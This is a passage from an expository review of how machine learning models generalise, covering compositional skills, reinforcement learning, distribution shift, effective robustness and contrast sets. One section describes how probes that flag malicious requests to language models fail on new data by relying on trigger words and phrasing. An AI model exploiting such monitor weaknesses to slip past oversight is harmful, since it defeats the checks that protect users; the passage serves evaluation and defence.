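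Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. One copy trained only on single operations and another only on sequences, for the same number of training steps. Both trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and took tests of length up to 30. For sequences, length means both the initial size of the data structure and the number of operations. The output limit rose with length, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. They ran three kinds of test, each repeated three times:

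| Test | What the model has to do | After training on single operations | After training on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated operation | Insert many items | Marginal gain on sequences | Clear gain on both sequences and single operations |
| Two alternating operations | Insert and delete in random order | Little or no gain on sequences | Clear gain on sequences; about equal on single operations |
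| Branching | Build a tree by splitting an interval, solving both halves and merging the results | Near zero on whole trees as they grow | Much better on whole trees, but also falls sharply with size |

Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern with alternating operations. He et al. conclude that training on parts transfers poorly to combinations, but training on combinations transfers well to parts.

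The advice to train on combinations is well supported, but the reason for the difference is less certain. Models trained on sequences got more practice in the same number of training steps, because each sequence contained at least five operations and each single-operation problem only one. Small differences in accuracy per operation could also produce large differences in the results. In the branching test, every model was near the maximum on the individual operations, but a tree over ten numbers takes 47 operations (two for each of the ten leaves, three for each of the nine other nodes). Two models with 98% and 99.5% accuracy per operation would look almost the same on individual operations, but they would get 39% and 79% of such trees right. He and colleagues list this build-up of errors as one of two causes. The other is that operations inside a sequence receive inputs that are rare in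 single-operation training.

They also tested the sequence-trained approach on other kinds of change. In a binary search tree, smaller values go to the left of each node and larger ones to the right, so inserting values in an uneven order produces a lopsided tree. The trained model beat the original at every degree of skew, with the largest advantage on balanced trees. In a graph task, the model had to connect two values if their difference exceeded a threshold. Training used a threshold of 30, and the trained model also beat the original at 10 and 50, with a smaller gain at 50, where the graph has fewer connections.

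Gains were much smaller on tasks that needed a skill absent from training. One such task was building a tree from two-dimensional points instead of single numbers, which requires splitting the points along one dimension at a time. Training on this task helped far more than training on ordinary trees. Gains were also modest when the tree problem appeared as a story about patients booking appointments. These results reflect failures to acquire or recognise a component skill, so they are weak evidence about composition.

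The same asymmetry appeared in a small trial with tool use. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on 300 requests that needed either one function call or several, and was tested on 300 requests. The calls in the multi-call requests were parallel, for instance a weather query for each of several cities, so the trial tested whether the model could produce several calls at once, not whether it could feed the result of one call into another.

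### Does reinforcement learning create new combinations?

A model that improves after reinforcement learning may have learned a new way to combine its skills, or it may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes the evidence on both sides of this dispute.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were far ahead at one attempt, but their advantage often disappeared when both had many attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt,

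pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. On this view, the model could already produce the solutions, and training made it produce them more often.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) provides the main evidence on new task combinations. Yuan and colleagues first taught models individual string functions without showing them the compositions. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to compose the functions, and this ability transferred to new settings.

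The two results are compatible because the models started from different states. Qu proposes testing before training whether the model can do each part alone and whether it ever produces a complete solution in many attempts.

| Parts work alone? | Complete solutions appear? | What this suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training can amplify existing solutions | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
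| Yes | Rarely or never | The model lacks the combination | Worked examples of combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for intermediate steps |
| No | Rarely or never | The model lacks some of the parts | Teach the parts first |
| No | Yes | The tester has the wrong list of parts, or the model uses memory or a shortcut | Check the test |

A case from the second row would be evidence for a new combination if pass@k at a large k rose after training. A rise in pass@1 alone would be consistent with either side. But a large k also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. If there are ten possible answers, random guessing succeeds at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes.

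Qu also tested the idea on three small language models with synthetic tasks. Some models could do every part reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training and so never received a reward. With a modest number of worked examples of combinations, reinforcement learning produced substantial gains. A failure to learn a combination may only show that the training run was too short. In He and colleagues' set-up, each run generated 19,200 answers (128 × 5 × 30). A solution that appears once in 100 attempts would have turned up about 192 times, but one that appears once in 100,000 would probably not have turned up at all.

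*Composition-RL* (2026) provides larger gains on more realistic problems. It builds training problems by chaining existing ones, so that the model needs the answer to one problem to solve the next. On test problems chained to depth three, average accuracy over eight attempts was higher for models that trained on chained problems than for those that trained without them:

| Model size (parameters) | Without chained training | With chained training |
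|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Only 0.43% of the answers analysed had a correct final result after a wrong intermediate one, so shortcuts probably played little part. But better performance on the individual problems could explain much of the gain. If each chain consists of three independent problems of equal difficulty, the smallest model's rise from 40.3% to 69.4% corresponds to a rise from 74% to 89% in accuracy per problem. Training on chains also raised scores on standard tests, which fits this explanation. The chained score would have to rise by more than the scores on the individual problems predict to show that composition itself improved.

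### Adding clauses to word problems

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) lengthened 50 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems, by adding one to six clauses to each. For example, they added more boxes to a question about the total number of crayons in several boxes. All ten open models they tested, including some tuned for mathematics, became less accurate as the number of clauses grew.

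Errors on individual operations would cause some decline even without a failure of composition. A typical new clause adds a multiplication and an addition, so six clauses add 12 operations. At 99% accuracy per operation, the added operations would reduce a score by about 11%, and at 95% by almost half. The added clauses can also make the arithmetic harder. One original question asks how many sheep three cities have together, and the answer is 260. In the version with six more clauses, each owner has a multiple of the next one's sheep, and the answer is 327,720. A fairer comparison would keep the numbers small and include a plain sum with the same terms, so that testers could subtract the errors due to arithmetic.

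Zhao and colleagues also found that some models added up a long list of numbers wrongly, while others left out a term, counted one twice or confused units. These errors can overlap. In the example of a missing term, the model left 100 kg of guavas out of a total and also added the remaining numbers wrongly, giving 4,000 instead of 3,800. Scoring only the final answer would have counted both mistakes as one error of unknown type.

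The dropped and repeated terms are the main link to the rest of their work, which studies small transformers trained from scratch. When these models sorted numbers, they sometimes mixed the digits of two inputs, for example by turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. This happened in 6.6% of cases when each number had the larger digit in at least one position, as here, and in 3.6% when one number had the larger digit wherever they differed. Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to competition between skills that the model learned in parallel instead of in a logical order. They say that the word problems do not prove that large models have the same mechanism. The similar errors hint at a shared mechanism, but a model could also drop a term because the list is long.

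### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a more dramatic failure. The Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and the researchers took 25 samples per model at each difficulty level.

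In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or close to it beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

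*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the output limit could have caused the failures. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the *Comment* estimates 10 tokens per move (corrected from five in its first version). If the model writes the list of moves once, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which is over the limit. If it rewrites the whole list after each move, the total is roughly 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens, which exceeds the limit at seven disks.

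The objection therefore depends on what the models wrote. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks, the size at which Shojaee and colleagues had found almost complete collapse. The models never ran out of their 30,000 tokens, although rewriting the full list of moves after each move would have taken over 300,000. The output limit is therefore a poor explanation for failures at eight disks, but it is decisive when a model has to list every move for 13 or more disks.

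Some configurations of the River Crossing puzzle were mathematically unsolvable, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for more than three pairs, but with that boat there is no solution for six or more pairs. A zero on those items doesn't measure the model's ability. Removing them would still leave the failures on the other three puzzles.

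Accumulated errors, which neither objection addresses, could also produce a sudden collapse. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time, regardless of puzzle size, would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. Accumulated errors would also explain why an algorithm did not help, since an algorithm specifies the moves but doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying them out. They would not explain why the chains of thought became shorter.

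The results therefore show that these models, from early 2025, could not reliably write out long solutions. They don't establish that the models could not plan, or that accuracy fell because the models reasoned differently. To separate these explanations, a tester could measure accuracy on single moves from positions throughout the puzzle, and let the model write a program that generates the moves instead of listing every move itself.

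Shojaee and colleagues' comparison of models with and without reasoning is also relevant to the dispute about reinforcement learning. With equal numbers of tokens, the two kinds of model had similar pass@k on MATH-500, an established mathematics benchmark, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Whether a model without reasoning training can match a reasoning model therefore depends on the test, perhaps partly because questions from older benchmarks have leaked into training data.

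### Models that tie until the data shift

Comparing two methods only in-distribution may miss a large difference between them. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers from scratch to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with arithmetic modulo 10. One model used ordinary chain of thought, so it could see all previous steps. The other was recursive. It opened a new context for each subproblem, saw only that subproblem, and passed back only the answer. Both models used the same type of network and trained on the same expressions.

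In one experiment, the training data contained only expressions whose full working took up to 595 tokens. Accuracy on the final answer was as follows:

| Length of the working, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2.5–3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On the longest expressions, the chain-of-thought model did no better than guessing among the ten possible answers. But the shift was much smaller for the recursive model, because a long expression breaks down into short subproblems, most of which resemble those in training. Its accuracy fell most at the greatest lengths, where some subproblems were also longer than any in training.

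Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data to find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned. In one case, a value from an intermediate step always equalled the final answer during training but not in the test. The chain-of-thought model scored 100% in-distribution and 7% on the test, where it gave the planted value 93% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see that value, scored 87%. Recording a model's wrong answers can therefore identify a shortcut that accuracy alone would not reveal, provided the tester has a specific shortcut in mind.

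In another of the six constructions, the chain-of-thought model scored 99.7% in-distribution and the recursive model scored 90.3%, so a developer choosing on these scores would have picked the chain-of-thought model. Once the shortcut no longer worked, the chain-of-thought model scored 0.3% and the recursive model scored 86.0%.

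## Measuring performance under natural shift

In that experiment, the researchers deliberately lengthened the expressions. A test of natural shift uses changes that no experimenter designed, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or users starting to ask about other things.

1. Find data that differ for a real reason, such as another place, a later year, another group of people, or a second team that repeats the original collection. Don't select examples by what a model gets wrong.
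2. Keep the labelling rule the same. If the new hospital counts borderline cases as pneumonia and the old one did not, part of any fall in accuracy is a disagreement between doctors. One group of people can label a sample from both sets to check this.
3. Score many models on both sets, not just the model of interest.
4. Plot accuracy on the new data against in-distribution accuracy, fit the trend, and see how far the model of interest lies from it.

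ImageNet-A shows why the warning in step 1 matters, because its photos were selected for the errors of one classifier, a ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The trend bends at the ResNet-50's accuracy because of how the photos were chosen.

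Two resources recur in this literature. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos, which Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by following the original procedure again. WILDS is a suite of ten data sets from real applications, including satellite images from later years, wildlife photos from new cameras and tissue slides from a new hospital. (A fresh test set made by an old recipe can also reveal contamination, which is the purpose of GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K.)

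### Why a fall in accuracy misleads

Models of many architectures lost 11–14% in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The drop may reflect a harder test set rather than a failure to generalise. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was built and, after correcting for them, put the drop at 3.6%.

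Comparing two models by how much accuracy they lose can also mislead. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that drops from 80% on the original data to 75% on the new data, and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second model loses more but is still more accurate on the new data. Models that do better on the original data usually do better on the new data too, so it is more useful to compare a model's accuracy on the new data with what one would expect given its original accuracy.

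### Effective robustness

To calculate effective robustness, Taori and colleagues take the accuracy under shift and subtract the accuracy that a trend line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_in(f))

The function β comes from a fit over baseline models, which are ordinary models without the method under test. The fit is a straight line on the logit scale:

logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

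The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers more distance than a rise from 50% to 51%, which hardly changes them. A line fitted on this scale also can never predict an accuracy above 100%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the trends become much straighter on this scale or on the closely related probit scale.

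Suppose the baseline models give a slope w of 0.9 and an intercept b of −0.6 (both invented):

| In-distribution accuracy | Logit | 0.9 × logit − 0.6 | Predicted accuracy under shift | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.648 | 65.6% | 14.4 points |
| 90% | 2.197 | 1.378 | 79.9% | 10.1 points |
| 95% | 2.944 | 2.050 | 88.6% | 6.4 points |

A model with 80% accuracy in-distribution and 69% under shift has an effective robustness of +3.4 points. Another model falls from 95% to 86%, a drop of nine points instead of eleven, but its effective robustness is −2.6 points. This is because the drop predicted by this line shrinks as models improve, even without any special robustness, as the last column shows.

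Whether +3.4 points can be distinguished from sampling error depends on the size of the test sets. With 1,000 examples in each, the standard error of the 69% is about 1.5 points. Sampling error in the 80% adds about 1.6 points of uncertainty to the prediction, which brings the combined standard error to about 2.2 points and puts the result about one and a half standard errors from zero. With 10,000 examples in each set, the combined error is 0.7 points and the result is about five standard errors from zero. Neither combined error includes the uncertainty of the fitted line or the noise floor.

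Fitting a line requires baseline models with a wide range of accuracies. Training models on less data and scoring them before training finishes can produce that range with little compute. Miller and colleagues trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, ranging from 1% to 80% of the data. They also scored unfinished models after every pass through the data. All of these models fell on the same line as fully trained models. The range should include the accuracy of the model under test, because the line may not stay straight outside it.

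A high ρ is not enough to recommend a method, because a method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method:

τ = acc_shift(with the method) − acc_shift(without it)

One test used neighbouring video frames that look alike to people but often get different predictions from a classifier. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, gave an average effective robustness (ρ) of +6.7 points on this test. For ResNet-50 models the average τ was −8.5 points, so choosing the method for its effective robustness would, on average, have produced a classifier that was less accurate on these frames.

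### Does synthetic robustness carry over?

Taori and colleagues (2020) found only a weak link between image models' robustness to artificial noise and blur and their robustness to natural shifts. This is evidence against using artificial corruptions in place of natural test data, which are expensive to collect. Of the 204 models in the study, they used the 78 standard ones to fit a trend between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on shifted data. They then looked for other models that did better on shifted data than this trend predicted.

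Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with the accuracy drop under adversarial attack. Several models had high effective robustness to image corruptions but little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception to the lack of progress on natural shifts, but the gains were small and uneven. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points across the ordinary natural shifts. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images from a Google collection, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2. On ImageNetV2, the drop in accuracy shrank from 8.6% to 7.5% in the best case.

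Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the general conclusion. They collected new natural test sets and tried data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The methods included AugMix, which chains simple image operations at random, and their own DeepAugment, which distorts images by altering the internals of an image-processing network. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50, so lower is better.

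| Natural shift | Augmentation | In-distribution error, without → with | Error under shift, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | DeepAugment and AugMix | 7.9% → 8.0% | 63.9% → 53.2% |
| Blurry photos from Flickr | DeepAugment and AugMix | 23.9% → 24.2% | 58.7% → 51.7% |
| Storefronts in France, after training on North America | AugMix | 27.2% → 26.6% | 56.7% → 55.4% |

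(The in-distribution figures for the blurry photos are for all of ImageNet; the photos themselves cover 100 of its classes.)

On renditions and blurry photos, the augmented model gained 7 to 11 points without becoming more accurate on ordinary photos, so better in-distribution accuracy can't explain the improvement. Methods that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blur. On French storefronts, where the error rate had doubled, no augmentation reduced it much. Photos from an older camera or an earlier year had raised the error by less than two points before augmentation. In another test, which varied the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes in photos, no method substantially improved results beyond what in-distribution performance explained.

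The two groups disagree less about the data than about how far to generalise from them. When Taori and colleagues analysed ImageNet-R, they measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination of augmentations. They had also said that, despite their averages, particular synthetic changes might still predict particular natural ones. Renditions and blur alter texture and fine detail, as do the augmentations. French shops differ in their architecture and design, which noise and distortion don't imitate. The most likely reading is that synthetic robustness carries over when the natural shift changes the same features, and seldom otherwise. But this rests on a handful of data sets and on image classifiers from 2020 or earlier. Anyone relying on a synthetic test should first show that it ranks models in the same order as a sample of the natural data.

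It is also hard to tell whether more varied training data makes models more robust to shift. Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images barely changed the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R (63.9% to 62.8%). Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram images cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram contains many drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's makers had told their annotators to leave out, so ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for the Instagram model.

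### Models trained on different data

The same problem affects the horizontal axis of the plot. Effective robustness compares models at equal in-distribution accuracy, but a test set is in-distribution only for models trained on matching data.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions and can then classify photos without further training. Earlier work had credited CLIP models with exceptional effective robustness, using ImageNet as the in-distribution test. Shi and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photos, with models trained on ImageNet. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were more accurate on shifted data than the ImageNet models, so they looked more robust. When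 the models were matched on YFCC test accuracy instead, the ImageNet models were mostly more accurate on shifted data.

Both plots contain the same models and the same scores on the shifted data. A model does relatively poorly on a test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low score under shift, and an unremarkable score then looks impressive. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from both in-distribution accuracies at once:

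logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b

Here x is the accuracy on the ImageNet test and y is the accuracy on the test that matches the other training set, so the fit is now a plane instead of a line. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the apparent advantage of the YFCC models shrank from 2.6 points to 0.8. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, it shrank from 6.0 points to 0.0.

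Part of that follows from the method, because the fit included the YFCC and LAION models, and a least-squares fit moves the average deviation of its own data towards zero. Two other results are more convincing. On ImageNet-R, the share of variation that the fit explained for the LAION comparison (R²) rose from 0.22 to 0.98, so the models do lie close to one plane. Shi and colleagues also tested downloaded CLIP models that were not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION, the average advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

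The method requires a test set for each training distribution, so testers must know something about what each model trained on. This rules out most commercial language models. The method also assumes that the training sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted data. When neither condition holds, testers can still report both raw accuracies, but they have no sound basis for saying that one model is more robust than the other for its level of ability.

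### When accuracy on the line holds

Measuring effective robustness requires a trend to compare against. Miller and colleagues looked for one in more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and often found it. They call the pattern "accuracy on the line".

| Shift | R² of the linear fit | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a repeated collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
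| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018, worst region (WILDS) | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos to new cameras, pretrained models (WILDS) | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos to new cameras, models trained from scratch (WILDS) | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the architecture, the optimiser's settings, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved them off it. On the wildlife photos, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, perhaps because ImageNet's photos show animals from more angles than a fixed camera does. A single line fitted to both groups would have predicted performance poorly for both.

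Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and adds a displacement in a random direction. If Φ⁻¹ is the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, then

Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_in)

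and the error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a classifier at 90% drops to about 82%. The displacement hardly matters because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any classifier chosen beforehand, and so doesn't favour one classifier over another.

Under the model, the line should break in three cases: an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses a direction that hurts some of them more than others, the pretraining data contains information about the shift, or the clouds change shape and not just size. Miller and colleagues tested the last case by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

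### Where the line fails

The clearest failure in Miller and colleagues' data is Camelyon17, the WILDS task of finding tumour tissue on slides. The slides come from several hospitals, which differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and the test uses a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, so in-distribution accuracy is almost no help in choosing among these models for a new hospital. In such a case there is no useful β to subtract, and a tester should report the shifted accuracies and their range.

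Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real data sets on which models that did better in-distribution did worse under shift. Researchers commonly select models by in-distribution score before testing for generalisation, which on these data sets discards the models that would do best under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show one way this can happen. When the training data are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the noise, which lowers its accuracy under shift.

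A good fit can also hide such a reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four sources, and tested them on a fifth. Over the whole test set, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the fifth source was 0.86. They then searched for the subset with the lowest correlation and found one of 55,000 images, out of 71,433, where it was −0.60. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

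Searching tens of thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation will probably turn one up for the models used in the search, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The reversed subset was about half of the test set for toxic online comments, but only 6% for PACS, a test of recognising objects in sketches. The method can't identify in advance which patients belong to the subset, because it selects images by the models' results. Splitting the scores by a recorded attribute, such as diagnosis or scanner, is less thorough but identifies a group that a hospital can act on.

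*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, cues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks still show a tight fit to the line, which makes effective robustness easy to compute but suggests that they don't test for reliance on such cues. The paper recommends looking for events that broke an old correlation, such as a pandemic.

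Labels for the new data are often the bottleneck. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial workaround. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree tends to follow one too, and agreement can be measured without labels. A tester can therefore check for a trend before paying for labels, but can't use this method to confirm that the labelling rule stayed the same.

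### Language models and agents

Most of this work concerns images. For text, Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier results in which in-distribution accuracy did not straightforwardly predict accuracy under shift. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), large language models cope with mild changes in their input because they were trained on so much text, but their performance can drop abruptly when the input is in another language or uses highly specialised jargon.

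"In-distribution" is also harder to define for a model whose training data are broad and private. One solution is to take users' prompts as the reference and measure how later or different prompts depart from them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) takes this approach, using a measure of shift that needs no labels. By its own account, it is the first study to measure natural shifts in prompts and examine their effects on deployed language models.

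A developer can estimate a model's performance on new data without running a new test by reweighting its old scores. Suppose a support chatbot correctly answers 90% of simple questions and 60% of complicated ones. If 80% of the old questions were simple, its overall score was 84%. If only half of the new ones are simple, the estimate is 75%. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that such estimates can be too optimistic. They adjust only for differences that a language model can pick up from the text, and the new questions may differ in other ways that affect the answers. The developer would therefore still need to score the chatbot on a labelled sample of the new users' questions.

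There is even less evidence on agents, which are models that act over many steps. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tests them in a game with noisy sensors, hidden information and changing rules, first with all these conditions together and then with each one alone. The conditions resemble deployment, but the experimenters created them, so this is targeted shift. A test of natural shift could run the same agents on tasks that people in an office logged before and after it changed its software.

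### A probe for malicious requests

Safety tools face natural shift as soon as they are deployed. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, for instance to flag malicious requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports in-distribution accuracy above 98% for every combination of model and data set. On data from other sources, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, to nearly zero in some cases. The authors conclude that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes these patterns as trigger words and the phrasing of instructions.

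Guessing gets half of a balanced two-way test right, so a score near zero means either that the probe reversed the classes or that the test contained mostly one class, for example only malicious requests, and the probe missed nearly all of them. Reporting missed attacks and false alarms separately would show which happened.

*Prompted to Discriminate* also cites a smaller drop from Fomin (2026), who used a stricter design called leave-one-dataset-out. The tester trains the classifier on all the available datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious request higher than a random harmless one, was 8 to 16 points lower than with random splits of the same data. The choice of measure may partly explain why this drop is smaller than the larger falls. Accuracy depends on a fixed threshold for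 raising the alarm, so if all scores drift upwards on new data, accuracy can collapse while the ranking, and so the AUC, stays the same. A new threshold would fix that problem, but it would not fix a classifier that ranks requests wrongly.

The cause of Fomin's gap is not settled. The classifiers may have learned to recognise the data sets, though the shortcuts of this kind that Fomin could isolate did not account for the gap. Differences in labelling are another possibility to check, since two teams may define "malicious" differently.

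Effective robustness would help to compare probes, but it requires fitting a trend across a range of in-distribution accuracies, and there is no such range when every probe scores above 98%. Training some probes on much smaller samples would provide one. The held-out data should also resemble the traffic that the probe will monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers misuse probes for Google's models, reports that probes struggle with shifts to long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A test on short single requests from another data set would miss both shifts.

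## Testing targeted shift by changing one chosen feature

The probes for malicious requests did badly on data from other sources, perhaps because they had learned trigger words. Their scores can't confirm this, because the topics, lengths and labelling of the requests may also have changed. A targeted test changes only the suspected trigger words. "How do I kill a frozen process?" and "How do I stop a frozen process?" are equally harmless, so a probe that flags only the question with "kill" is reacting to that word.

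1. Name the feature that the model may rely on, and the error that this should cause.
2. Build pairs of items that differ only in that feature.
3. Check the right answer to both items. A program can do this for arithmetic. Most questions about language need people, preferably not the ones who wrote the edits.
4. Add a control edit of similar size that leaves the feature alone, such as "stuck" for "frozen". If it changes the output just as often, the model is sensitive to rewording in general.
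5. Score pairs instead of single items, and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both items right.

Scoring items individually can hide a probe's reliance on a keyword. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request that both contain "kill". A probe that flags every request with that word classifies 50% of the items correctly, but it never gets both items in a pair right.

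### Three kinds of edit

| Design | What the tester changes | Right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | A feature that should not matter | Stays the same | A different name in a word problem |
| Contrast set | A feature that should matter | Changes | "Before" becomes "after" in a question about the order of events |
| Counterfactual task | The convention for solving the task | Usually changes, though the item does not | Addition in base nine |

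A model that gives the same answer to every input gets a perfect score on an invariance test if the tester only counts changed outputs. Adding a contrast set reveals the problem, because the two inputs in a contrast pair have different correct answers and the model will get at least one wrong.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made contrast sets for ten language data sets. Researchers who knew each data set well edited test items by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. For each data set, they then scored a model at or near the state of the art. The model counts as consistent on a contrast set if it gets the original item and all its edited versions right.

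| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photos? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (English parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

(The item scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, where the measure gives credit for partly correct ones.)

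The parsing result shows why it is useful to score sentences in pairs. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last phrase belongs to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to "spaghetti". If the parser's errors on the two sentences of a pair were independent, it would get about 0.647 × 0.460 ≈ 30% of the pairs right. It got 17.3%, so it must often have attached the phrase to the same kind of word in both sentences. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser could almost never change its choice in response to the content of the phrase.

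Some of the DROP edits made the questions harder by adding reasoning steps. But the model scored 67.5 on those edits and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events, so the extra steps were probably not the main cause of the fall in its score. A high score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a low one, because the edits cover only a few of the possible changes to each item.

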